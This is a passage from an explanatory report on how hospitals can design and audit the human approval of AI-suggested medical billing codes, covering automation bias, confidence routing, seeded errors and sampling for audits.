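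**Lack of authority** means the reviewer approves a code they think is wrong, or doesn't know they can refuse it. The Journal of AHIMA's *HIM's Role in Educating Providers on Computer-Assisted Coding* warns that clinicians who approve codes in their own offices may lack the confidence to override a suggestion, and that the software may not make the option apparent. This is a professional's opinion, not a measurement, but it is easy to check on the screen whether the option is apparent.

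Extra work has a similar effect. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one suggested by the AI. Those participants accepted more wrong figures but also more correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Both groups had the same AI and the same reasons to trust it, so the difference came from the added work of rejecting a figure.

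Financial pressure should affect some codes more than others. If reviewers more often approve wrong suggestions that raise the payment than equally wrong ones that don't, trust in the software is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since they would trust it for both. At Kaiser, where physicians allegedly faced bonuses and extra paperwork, this kind of pressure probably explains many of the approvals. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and the bonus made no difference. But that doesn't show that coders would resist pressure to bring in revenue, because the bonus was small and rewarded accuracy.

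**Lack of knowledge** can cause errors even when the coder works without the software. A coder who would add E87.1 for a single sodium result without any suggestion needs training in the rule, and turning the software off wouldn't help.

A hospital can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. Suppose it takes 100 charts that auditors have found do not support a hyponatremia code. It randomly assigns its coders to four groups, and every coder codes all 100 charts under their group's conditions. The table gives invented figures for the average number of charts on which a coder in each group reported hyponatremia.

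| | Normal time | Double time |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 10 | 8 |
| Software suggests E87.1 | 40 | 25 |

The suggestion adds 30 wrong codes when coders work at normal speed and 17 when they have twice as long. Lack of time therefore accounts for a large part of the problem, and a hospital that only retrained its coders would leave them short of time. The 8 wrong codes that coders add with plenty of time and no suggestion point to a gap in their knowledge.

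The remaining 17 could still have more than one cause. The hospital could ask the coders, in confidence and with no effect on the claim, whether they believed each code they approved was right. If they say they believed 7 of the 25 were wrong, they approved those 7 because of pressure or the trouble of rejecting a suggestion. That leaves about 10 codes that coders had time to check, were free to reject, would have left off if working alone, and sincerely believed were correct. Those 10 are the best estimate of automation bias in this example, and are a quarter of the 40 wrong approvals the hospital would see on an ordinary day.

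## Designing the approval step

Many of the conditions that lead reviewers to approve wrong codes come from choices the hospital made, or left to the vendor, when it set up the software. Almost no trials have compared these choices among medical coders, so the case for each rests on coding rules, experiments in other fields and some arithmetic.

### Who approves

A code can be wrong because the record doesn't support it or because the patient never had the condition, and no single reviewer is well placed to catch both errors.

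Coders judge whether the code matches the record. Under the official guidelines (CDC, 2026), a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to support the code, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. Suppose a doctor writes "acute blood loss anemia" for a patient whose blood count stayed normal. The coder may notice the conflict but can't overrule the doctor, and has to ask about it.

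Coders also know whose notes count. A nurse can document the stage of a pressure ulcer, and a dietitian can document a patient's body mass index, but the diagnosis of the ulcer or of obesity has to come from the provider. Software that reads the whole chart could easily suggest malnutrition from a dietitian's note. A doctor's signature under that note doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't reliably show that the doctor agreed with the diagnosis, according to AHIMA and ACDIS's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026). (ACDIS is the association for documentation specialists.)

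The treating clinician is the best judge of whether the patient had the condition, but the answer is only as good as the question. AHIMA and ACDIS apply their rules for written queries to software prompts and "nudges" too. A prompt:

- may not use a yes/no question to introduce a new diagnosis
- has to give findings without interpreting them, so it can report a hemoglobin of 10 but not call it "anemia"
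- may not mention payment
- may not highlight any of the answers
- has to let the clinician give a different explanation

These are professional standards, not law, and they still allow prompts that lead the clinician. They set no minimum number of answers, and one of the published examples offers only chronic respiratory failure and "other explanation", which the clinician has to spell out, so clicking on the diagnosis is quicker than typing an alternative. "Not clinically significant" is an optional answer, and a hospital would do well to add it to every prompt about a laboratory result.

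The choice of reviewer affects which errors the approval step can stop. In a hypothetical audit of 100 billed D62 codes, 40 are wrong. In 5 of these, no provider documented anemia, and in the other 35, a provider documented anemia that the patient didn't have. A perfect coder would have stopped the first 5 but could only have asked the provider about the other 35.

A second reviewer can look for those conflicts, and helps most when working without seeing the first decision, as the death certificate coders did from 1970. If the staff time for a second review costs $7 (also invented) and a wrong E87.1 costs the insurer $1,291, the reviews save more than they cost if they stop at least one wrong code per 184 reviews. But the hospital pays the $7 and the insurer keeps the savings, so a hospital that looks only at its own budget has little reason to add a second review.

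### Before or after the reviewer reads the record

Coders usually see the suggested codes while they read the record, which is fast and helps them find diagnoses they would have missed. Remer (2017), a physician and documentation consultant, warned in *CAC's a Tool, Not a Panacea* that coders can slip into accepting, rejecting or ignoring these codes without working out what happened to the patient.

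In one of her examples, a hospital was observing a patient with rib fractures, then admitted them for abnormal liver function caused by a gallstone in the bile duct. Only a radiology report mentioned the stone, though a progress note implied it. The software and the coder both chose the rib fractures as the principal diagnosis, which shows that a claim can be wrong even when every code listed is true of the patient.

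Alternatively, the coder can code the record before seeing the suggestions. Remer compares this with reading electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. When machines began printing an interpretation on the tracings, teachers urged doctors to read the tracing before the interpretation. She adds that doctors often read the interpretation first anyway because it was convenient.

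The experimental evidence favors having reviewers work alone before they see the AI's suggestion. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), which concerns computer programming, cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to engage with the task before seeing the answer, though this took them more effort. The method doesn't give complete protection, since the pathology staff who gave up correct answers had judged the same images alone two weeks earlier.

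Having coders work alone first also lets the hospital keep both their original answer and their final one. If a coder adds E87.1 only after seeing the software's suggestion, the log records the change, and an auditor can check whether it was right. When the suggestion comes first, the log records only the coder's approval, so an auditor can't tell whether the software changed the coder's mind.

Suppose a stay takes 20 minutes to code without suggestions, 12 with them, and 22 when the coder works alone first and then compares the two lists. Coding every stay alone first would take longer than having no software. If the hospital requires it for a random fifth of stays, the average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 22 = 14 minutes, which keeps three-quarters of the saving. New coders probably need to code a larger share alone first, since Remer doubts that they can judge diagnoses in context if they have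 never coded without software.

### What appears beside the suggestion

A hospital can show the suggested code alone or with a supporting passage, evidence against the code, or the software's confidence score.

Supporting passages save reviewers the most searching, but they also make a code look justified. A passage can look convincing even if it had no influence on the software's choice. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness and plausibility separately. A passage is faithful if the model's prediction depends on it, which they tested by deleting the passage or by deleting everything else. It is plausible if it resembles what a person would pick as evidence.

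The text a model relies on to suggest a code can differ from the text a medical professional would mark as evidence. PLM-ICD, the standard classifier, kept about three-quarters of its precision across the full set of codes when it read only the 200 tokens (word fragments) it had weighted most heavily. But those tokens overlapped little with the passages medical professionals had marked, scoring 9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2 Flash, a language model from Google, scored 37, and scored higher in tests on common codes when the researchers showed it some examples.

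The researchers gave Gemini a code and asked it to find support in the note. A vendor could do the same and display Gemini's passage next to PLM-ICD's suggestion. But a second program would have selected that passage to support the code, and a program asked to support hyponatremia will probably return the low sodium result whether or not a doctor mentioned the condition. A language model's account of its own reasoning isn't a safe substitute, because current models' written reasoning doesn't faithfully show how they reached a decision, as Motzfeldt and colleagues point out.

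Published scores for the passages that software highlights as evidence leave out wrong code suggestions, which matter most for over-coding. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compared software highlights with coders' evidence in 61 discharge summaries. In roughly 80% of cases, the best model highlighted at least one word that the coders had also marked. The test covered only correct codes, because coders don't mark evidence for codes that don't apply.

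That gap matters because a passage helps a reviewer only if wrong codes come with worse passages than correct ones. Suppose 80% of suggestions are correct, and the software finds a reasonable-looking passage for 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Among suggestions with such a passage, the share that are correct is

0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 81%

The passage is almost no evidence that the code is correct, although it probably feels like proof. If the software found a supporting passage for only 30% of the wrong codes, 93% of the codes with a passage would be correct. A buyer can ask for these two rates or measure them on a sample of rejected suggestions.

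Some of the text that the models highlighted in the study was poor evidence, even when the code was correct. They marked "ACE", from a blood pressure drug, as evidence of hypertension, and "anxiety" as evidence of depression. They also tended to mark the same diagnosis in several places, which can make one statement look like several.

Beckh and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to over-trust. They didn't test this on coders, but the programming paper cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. In the Chinese trial by You and colleagues, coders who rated the passages judged only about 4% of the sets useless. But good passages were also meant to let coders skip the rest of the record, and American guidelines call for a full review. Some experienced coders told Remer they had to force themselves to read the text the software hadn't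 highlighted.

Hiding the passages isn't obviously better. A coder who has to search 40 pages for each code may give up and approve it.

**Evidence against the code** is the most promising addition, although none of these coding studies tested it. For a suggested E87.1, the screen could show the sodium of 129 and a later note attributing it to a contaminated sample. It could also state that the software found no provider note mentioning low sodium. A coder can verify a contrary note in seconds. The software will miss some contrary evidence, so showing none could reassure the coder too much.

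Confidence figures are hard to use. A coder who sees "97%" may reasonably take it as the chance that the hospital can bill the code, when it is usually the chance that past coders would have billed it. A high figure also doesn't mean that the highlighted passage is good evidence for the code. In the study by Beckh and colleagues, one model gave an average probability of 0.61 to codes whose highlights matched the coders' evidence exactly and 0.69 to codes whose highlights matched only in part. It is probably better to keep the figures off the screen until the hospital has checked them against audited codes.

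### Which cases skip review

Confidence figures can also determine what needs human review. Under routing by confidence, codes or whole stays above a cut-off go straight to billing and the rest go to a coder, so coders can spend their time on hard cases. Nair, in *Coding Automation Transformed*, written for AGS Health, a company that sells coding services, says current products automate 30% to 40% of the work at first in simple settings such as radiology. He says this share can later exceed 50%, but complex specialties need much more human review.

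A strict confidence cut-off can leave very little to automate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) tested routing on hospital records from MIMIC, using requests for an insurer's advance approval as its example. With no cut-off, the model was right for 35% of encounters. At a cut-off of 0.6, only 8% of encounters qualified, and the model was right for 86% of them. At 0.95, it was right for 98.6% of those that qualified, but more than 99% of the work still went to people. The task wasn't coding, and a better model would do better, but any hospital has to trade accuracy against the amount of work it automates.

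The tradeoff is worse for whole stays than for single codes, because every code on the claim has to be correct. If each of 12 codes has a 98% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are correct is 0.98¹², or about 78%.

A model can also make the same error repeatedly with high confidence, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a hospital's coders have billed hyponatremia (E87.1) for years whenever a patient's sodium fell below 130. A classifier trained on their claims gives the code a probability of 0.95 in all such cases. The coders would have billed it in 95 of the next 100, so the probability looks perfectly calibrated. An audit then finds that 40 of the 100 charts don't support the code because no provider mentioned low sodium.

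All 40 codes skipped review, and raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.94 would have stopped none of them. If each was the only CC on a pneumonia claim, the overpayment is 40 × $1,291, or $51,640. Random errors would partly cancel out, since some would add codes and others would miss them, but these errors all add codes. Software can also be biased toward under-coding. Motzfeldt and colleagues note that classifiers favor codes that were frequent in their training data and under-predict rare ones. When a whole stay skips review, no coder can add the codes the software missed.

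Better measures of confidence fix only part of this problem. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a model that reads images of bowel tissue. Choosing cases by the confidence the model stated in a single answer worked about as well as choosing at random, or slightly better. Asking several times and choosing the cases where its answers agreed raised accuracy by a further 8 to 13 points, averaged over all cut-offs. Asking repeatedly shows when a model is guessing, but a model that has learned the wrong rule about sodium will give the same wrong answer each time.

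Hospitals therefore need to send some codes to a person for reasons other than low confidence. In *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025), a study of labeling dialogue, an item went to an expert if the model's probability was below 0.6 or if the category was rare, however confident the model was. For billing, a hospital could also require review of any code that changes the payment and any code supported only by a laboratory value or an old problem list. It should also review a random sample of the remaining codes, because otherwise it won't find the errors that its rules miss.

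### Withholding a suggestion

Software can also withhold a suggestion when its confidence is low and leave the decision to the reviewer, which researchers call selective prediction. Designers often assume that people will then decide as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

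Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 real ones. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient could have any combination of the three. They read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see a version that withheld the harmful ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that this version withheld.

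The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. The system hid every wrong prediction and enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the hidden predictions. The table covers only the conditions that had hidden predictions.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
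| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment. It did not reduce missed conditions, which stayed a statistically significant 11 points above the level without AI. The 7-point gap in overall accuracy between withholding the predictions and using no AI was not significant.

When the AI didn't flag a condition, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, even though they had to tick a box confirming that the lack of a flag didn't mean that. Or the predictions shown may have drawn their attention away from other conditions. Missed conditions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests training might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers didn't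 test the difference for significance.

The design has two weaknesses that matter for coding. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the extra misses. Also, no working product can identify which of its predictions are wrong. A product that withholds uncertain predictions would still show the confident wrong ones, such as E87.1 in the sodium example, and would hide more correct ones.

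If coders respond as these clinicians did, withholding doubtful codes would reduce over-coding but leave more under-coding than if coders worked alone. An insurer might welcome that, but a hospital would not. Withholding is also harder to show on screen in coding, because the clinicians decided on the same three conditions every time, while a coder chooses from almost 75,000 codes. A message that the software has withheld its prediction on hyponatremia would itself suggest that code to the coder. If the screen shows nothing, the coder can't tell a withheld code from one the software never evaluated. Sending the whole stay to a coder who works without suggestions avoids both problems but loses the time the software would have saved.

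### How managers count the work

Any of these designs can fail if coders don't have time to use it. Nair reports productivity gains of 25% to 45% from automation, and a manager who reads such figures may raise the daily target to match. If a coder's target rises from 20 stays in an eight-hour day to 26, the time per stay falls from 24 minutes to 18.5. If reading the record takes 15 minutes either way, the time left for deciding on codes falls from 9 minutes to 3.5, so a 30% rise in output removes about 60% of the time for judgment. It is safer to introduce the software at the old target, measure what share of wrong suggestions coders catch, and raise the target only as long as that share doesn't fall.

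Bulk approval, in which one click accepts every remaining suggestion, saves time on codes that nobody disputes. It is fairly safe for codes that the coder entered before seeing the list. For any other code, it lets the coder approve it without looking at it. Rejecting a code should take no more clicks than accepting it, because people in the emissions experiment accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one required extra typing. If the hospital wants written reasons, it can ask for them on a random sample of both acceptances and rejections.

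What managers reward matters as much as speed. Suppose one coder adds 30 suggested codes, of which 24 are correct. Another adds 20, all correct, and removes 8 unsupported codes that were already on the draft claims. The first coder leads by 30 to 20 if managers count "codes captured", but the second leads by 28 to 24 if they count correct decisions, and the first also made 6 errors. Counting correct decisions takes more work than reading a total off a dashboard, because someone has to audit a sample or insert known errors.

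The Kaiser audit figures showed how much a search that only adds codes can inflate the total, so the system also needs a way to remove them. In a two-way review, the software also checks the codes already on the draft claim and lists those with the weakest support. The coder can delete a code that no provider documented or that the reporting rules exclude. If a provider did document the diagnosis but the findings don't seem to fit, the hospital sends what AHIMA and ACDIS call a clinical validation query. Among other options, the provider can answer that they have ruled out the diagnosis or that it is present, in which case the query asks for the evidence.

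The same kind of question can remove outdated entries from the problem list. In one of the association's examples, the clinician confirms that an old kidney injury has resolved, which should stop software from suggesting it at every later visit. Two-way review reduces the hospital's revenue and takes up clinicians' time, so whether management supports it is a fair test of whether they want accuracy. Like the rest of the process, it needs auditing, because a coder can follow a wrong suggestion to delete a code as easily as a wrong suggestion to add one.

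### One D62 suggestion, two approval steps

In a hypothetical case, a woman gives birth by cesarean section and her hemoglobin falls from 12.2 to 9.8. Her obstetrician orders another blood count the next morning, which shows 9.9. The obstetrician sends her home the day after without treating the drop. Nobody writes "anemia" in her chart, but the software suggests D62, the code whose use rose sharply in the insurers' data.

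In a poorly designed approval step, a box appears while the obstetrician is discharging a patient: "Add acute blood loss anemia?" It shows the patient's hemoglobin of 9.8 in red. Clicking "no" opens a field for a reason, so the obstetrician clicks "yes". That afternoon, a coder with a dozen charts left to finish sees D62, the code for this anemia, with 97% confidence and the obstetrician's answer as the supporting passage. The coder clicks "approve all". Both people have now approved the code, but the obstetrician assumed that someone in coding would check whether it was reportable, and the coder assumed that the obstetrician had made a diagnosis.

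A strong version takes longer:

1. The coder codes the chart without suggestions and leaves D62 out, because no provider has documented anemia.
2. The software then shows D62 with the three hemoglobin results. Beside them, it states that it found no diagnosis of anemia by a provider, no iron and no transfusion.
3. The coder can't approve the code on this evidence, but the repeat blood count might mean that the obstetrician was monitoring a real problem. The coder sends a query titled "Blood count after delivery" that lists the results and where they came from. The answers are "anemia due to acute blood loss", "not clinically significant", "unable to determine" and "other", with none of them highlighted.
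4. If the obstetrician chooses "not clinically significant", D62 stays off the claim and the hospital records a rejected suggestion. If she documents anemia, the coder checks that it meets the reporting rules. Because the code could raise the payment, a second clinician then reads the chart, without seeing the software's suggestion, and judges whether the findings support the diagnosis. If they don't seem to, the obstetrician gets a clinical validation query before the claim goes out.

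The strong version of the approval step could still put D62 on the claim, but the obstetrician would have chosen the diagnosis from several answers and a colleague would have checked it. This might take 15 minutes of staff time instead of one. Few hospitals could spend that long on every code, but they can use the grouper to find the stays where a single suggestion changes the payment and keep the full procedure for those.

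## Testing whether the approval step catches errors

A hospital can design its approval step carefully and still not know whether it catches errors. The acceptance rate that coding software usually reports is a poor measure of how many wrong codes reach the claim.

### What the acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose the software makes 10,000 suggestions, of which 800 are wrong. Reviewers reject 2% of the correct ones (184) and approve the other 9,016. The table shows the results at two catch rates.

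| Catch rate | Wrong codes rejected | Wrong codes billed | Suggestions approved | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 480 | 320 | 9,336 | 93.4% |
| 30% | 240 | 560 | 9,576 | 95.8% |

When the catch rate halves, the hospital bills 75% more wrong codes, but the acceptance rate rises by only 2.4 points. A manager might take the higher acceptance rate as a sign that the software has improved.

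Let *w* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of correct suggestions that reviewers reject. The acceptance rate is

**(1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) + *w*(1 − *c*)**

Many combinations of *w*, *r* and *c* give the same acceptance rate. Reviewers who rejected 664 correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones would also accept 93.4% of suggestions, and all 800 wrong codes would be on the claims.

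If a hospital knows how often the software is wrong, it can use the acceptance rate to detect when reviewers are missing errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development with generative models, recommends comparing reviewers' override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If 8% of suggestions are wrong and reviewers reject 2%, they catch at most a quarter of the errors.

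Accuracy targets have a similar weakness. 3M Health Information Systems' *What is autonomous coding* describes 95% accuracy as the industry standard for human coders. In the example, a catch rate of just 41% would make 95% of the approved codes correct. If the software's precision were 95%, reviewers could approve every suggestion and still meet the target.

The catch rate isn't enough on its own either, because a reviewer who rejects every suggestion has a catch rate of 100%. A hospital should always report it alongside the share of correct suggestions that reviewers reject.

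### A trial before purchase

GAO found few independent studies of how accurate these tools are, so a buyer may have only the vendor's word. One developer told GAO's researchers of more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital system, for example, which leaves open how many of the errors were extra codes and what reviewers did with them. A buyer can get better figures from a trial on its own past records:

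1. Draw records at random from a period after the software's training data ends.
2. Have two experienced coders code each record independently, without seeing the suggestions or the codes the hospital billed. A third coder settles disagreements. If both answers are defensible, count both as correct.
3. Run the software on the same records and calculate its precision and recall, with separate figures for codes that raise the payment.
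4. Have the coders who would use the product work through the records on its real screen. For each coder, a random half of the records come with suggestions and half without.
5. Calculate the catch rate, and check how often coders without suggestions add the same wrong codes themselves.

The reference codes need to come from more than one coder because individuals make many mistakes. *Large language models as medical code selectors* cites a study in which 23 clinicians coded simulated cases and only about half of the codes they entered were appropriate. Professional coders should do better, but Chomutare and colleagues acknowledged that relying on one senior coder could have biased their trial.

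The trial can be fairly small. If the software makes ten suggestions per record and 8% are wrong, 125 records would contain about 100 wrong suggestions. For a note-writing tool, the buyer should also ask how long the vendor keeps recordings and transcripts. GAO notes that some tools may not store them, which makes it hard to check a note against what the patient said.

A radiotherapy study offers a model for testing the approval screen itself. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) put deliberate errors into the approval steps of a program that plans cancer treatment. They told participants the test was about ease of use and didn't mention the errors.

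Four trainee doctors each checked ten treatment requests, two of which contained an error, and caught six of the eight errors. They complained that the condensed layout made mistakes easy to overlook. The researchers changed the layout, and five new trainees caught all ten errors. This is encouraging, but if the new layout had made no difference, there would have been about an 18% chance that both misses fell in the first group.

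The trainees' confidence did not match their performance. The two who missed an error rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5, and the two who caught both errors each gave a 4. In a different step, a radiation therapist pointed out every error aloud but was distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans. A trial therefore has to record what reviewers do, because they can notice an error and still leave it on the claim.

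Physicists checked the outlines of the areas to be treated, and in the final round none of them noticed that part of an outline was missing. The researchers decided that nobody should rely on the physicists' check to catch such errors and gave the job to the radiation oncologists. A hospital could reach the same conclusion about a prompt that clinicians answer while discharging a patient. It might keep the prompt for the information it provides but would need someone else to check the diagnosis.

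### Seeded errors in normal work

Coders may be more careful in a trial than in routine work. To measure their usual performance, a hospital can insert suggestions it knows are wrong (seeded errors) into that work.

Many airports test their security staff with software that adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

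Screeners who found more fake threats also found more real ones, so the scores measure something useful. But screeners did better on the fake threats than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. A hospital's coders will probably also catch a somewhat larger share of seeded errors than of real ones.

Part of the reason may be that some fake threats look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images. Of these, 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag.

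Coders would easily spot a prostate cancer code on a maternity chart, so seeded errors need to be more realistic. The most realistic ones are wrong suggestions that the software made on earlier charts and that auditors later confirmed as unsupported. The set should include errors that coders approved at the time, because the ones they rejected are probably easier to spot.

A hospital could run the test as follows:

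1. Two auditors confirm that the chart doesn't support the code.
2. The system adds the code to the coder's list with the same layout, kind of supporting passage and confidence figure as any other suggestion.
3. The coder finishes the chart, and the system records whether they approved the code.
4. The system deletes the code and runs the grouper again. Billing can't release the claim until this is done.
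5. The coder finds out whether they caught the error.

The fourth step has to be automatic, because a seeded error that reaches an insurer is a false diagnosis that the hospital created on purpose. A hospital should also never seed errors in prompts to clinicians about real patients. A clinician who accepted one would write a false diagnosis in the chart, and a colleague might treat the patient for it. Mock charts are safer for testing prompts.

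Coders should know that the program exists, as the airport screeners did, but not which suggestions are seeded. With immediate feedback, airport screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat. Giving coders feedback only after they finish the chart avoids this.

The same system can test for missed codes. It hides a correct suggestion from the list, records whether the coder adds the code anyway, and restores the code before billing if they don't.

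**The mix of seeded errors affects the measured catch rate.** Suppose a hospital seeds 50 obvious errors and 50 that break a coding rule, and coders catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the others. The overall catch rate is 60%. If 80% of the software's real errors break a coding rule and the rest are obvious, the catch rate on real errors is only 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. The hospital should therefore match the mix to the one found in its audits, or report the two rates separately.

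Seeded errors also become less useful over time. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but average scores still rose, perhaps because screeners had improved or because they recognized the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the images, starting with the easiest, once the average score approaches 90%.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If coders catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate could be well above or below 60%. With a catch rate of *p* in a sample of *n* errors, the 95% interval is approximately

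***p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)**

Here the formula gives 0.60 ± 0.096, or roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors, so it would be about 19 points with 25 errors and about 5 with 400. The formula treats each error as a separate test. If all 100 were versions of the same hyponatremia mistake, the uncertainty about coders' performance on other codes would be much larger than the calculated margin.

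Detecting a change in the catch rate takes more seeded errors. If a software upgrade lowered the true rate from 60% to 50%, the hospital would need about 385 seeded errors before the upgrade and 385 after it to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A large hospital can collect these within weeks, but a small one may be able to detect only larger drops.

Judging individual coders is harder still. At the airport, each screener typically needed about 100 fake threat images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences, such as mandatory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took an average of 214 images per person, while reaching 90% took 481.

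If one suggestion in 100 is a seeded error, a coder who reviews 300 suggestions a day will see 100 seeded errors in about seven weeks. Until then, the hospital can use all coders' combined results to judge the approval step, but it shouldn't rank its coders.

### Recoding a random sample blind

Seeded errors cover only the mistakes that someone thought to include. To find other mistakes, a coder can recode a random sample of finished stays without seeing the suggestions or the billed codes. The sample should include stays that skipped human review.

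Auditors need to select the sample independently of the software. RACmonitor's *AI in Auditing* warns that if a compliance team audits 5% of its discharges and AI flags determine which 5%, the pool is "already filtered". An error that the software can't detect would never enter the audit.

HCC Buddy's *GAO*, a post on a small trade site, proposes comparing the blind coder's list with the software's and auditing the codes that appear on only one list. This saves time because the two lists will usually share most of their codes. But it misses errors that the blind coder and the software both make, so a third person should check the differences and a small random sample of the matching codes.

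*Building an audit process that actually reflects reality*, from Nym, which sells autonomous coding, recommends hiding from reviewers whether a person or software coded each chart. It also recommends giving all reviewers the record as it stood at the same point in time. Otherwise, a doctor's note added after the claim went out could make an unsupported code look supported.

Recoding can also show how many of the software's real errors the reviewers catch, if the hospital audits rejected suggestions as well as approved ones. Take the earlier example, with 9,336 approved suggestions and 664 rejected ones. Auditors check 300 of the approved suggestions and find that 10 are wrong, which implies about 311 wrong approvals in total. They check 100 of the rejected ones and find that 72 were indeed wrong, which implies about 478 correct rejections. The estimated catch rate is

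478 ÷ (478 + 311) = 61%

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 10 wrong approvals. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. This method has an advantage over seeded errors because it uses the mistakes the software actually makes.

**Federal audit rules give some guidance on sample size.** Some health care companies that settle fraud cases accept a corporate integrity agreement, which requires regular reviews of their claims. Under a version of HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ* archived in 2017, most agreements start with a random sample of 50 claims or other units. If the net financial error rate is 5% or more, the reviewers must examine what went wrong in the company's systems and draw a larger sample. That sample must be large enough to estimate the total overpayment to within 25% at a 90% confidence level, for example $200,000 give or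 take $50,000.

HHS OIG's current FAQ requires the outside reviewers to include people with a nationally recognized coding certification and people who understand statistical sampling. The same mix of qualifications is sensible for a team of internal auditors.

However, these rules apply to claims, and a claim can be correct either because the software was right or because the reviewer corrected it. No official or professional body appears to have published a minimum catch rate for people who review AI-suggested codes, or a required number of seeded errors to test them with. GAO still lists oversight of these tools as an open question. England's national data security toolkit is no more specific. According to RDaSH, an NHS trust, it asks organizations to commit to "regularly evaluating and improving" their coded data. So hospitals have to set their own standards.

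### Codes that need their own sample

A random sample is a poor way to check a rare code. If 2% of stays have an unsupported diagnosis that adds thousands of dollars to the bill, a sample of 50 stays has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of them. If a code appears on one stay in 1,000, a sample of 300 will miss it about three-quarters of the time.

The solution is to list every stay with the code and draw a separate sample from that list. HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026) shows how much this can reveal. The audit examined acute stroke diagnoses, which raise payments to Medicare Advantage insurers. Stroke patients are normally hospitalized, so the auditors looked for patients whose stroke diagnosis came from a physician's record, with no matching hospital record that year. The diagnosis was unsupported for all 97 patients they sampled,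 according to LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M*.

The auditors chose a pattern that already suggested an error, so the result doesn't mean that all stroke codes are wrong. But 97 charts were enough to answer the question for that group, and a random sample of all members would have included very few charts from it.

Hospitals can do the same with several risky codes at once. In an audit of St. Francis Hospital, HHS OIG identified 3,192 claims from 2016 and 2017 that were at risk of billing errors and reviewed a random sample of 100. The auditors stratified the sample by dividing the claims into groups and sampling each one, so that chance couldn't leave a group out. For AI suggestions, the groups could be codes that raise the payment, codes that rest on a single laboratory value, and codes from an old problem list.

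The general sample is still necessary, because a hospital can't predict every problem. CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* (2014) describes an English audit that used both approaches, covering 8,990 episodes of care. The auditors selected 40 hospital trusts because earlier audits had found many errors that changed the payment, and another 10 at random. A hospital that combines the two kinds of sample has to weight the results, or the risky group will make the overall error rate look too high.

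A small sample with no errors doesn't prove that a code is safe. If *n* randomly chosen charts contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or about 5% for 60 charts.

### Whether the errors favor the hospital

Honest mistakes should lower payments as well as raise them. A hospital can test whether its errors tend to raise or lower payments by running the grouper on both the billed and the corrected codes for each stay in the random sample, then adding up the overpayments and underpayments separately.

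Suppose auditors recode 400 stays and find that 20 have the wrong payment. The hospital billed too much for 15 of them, by a total of $24,000, and too little for 5, by $7,000, so it overbilled by a net $17,000 in the sample. If each error were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The hospital is therefore probably over-coding more often than it under-codes.

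To learn whether the software is responsible, it would need the same figures from before the software arrived.

England's Audit Commission, which audited public bodies, reported both error rates and net financial effects for 2012–13. In three parts of its audit, 8.0%, 16.4% and 9.8% of cases had an error that affected the price. The net effects were much smaller because many errors canceled out. Hospitals had undercharged the local NHS bodies that paid them by 0.3% and 2.9% in the first two parts and overcharged them by 1.4% in the third.

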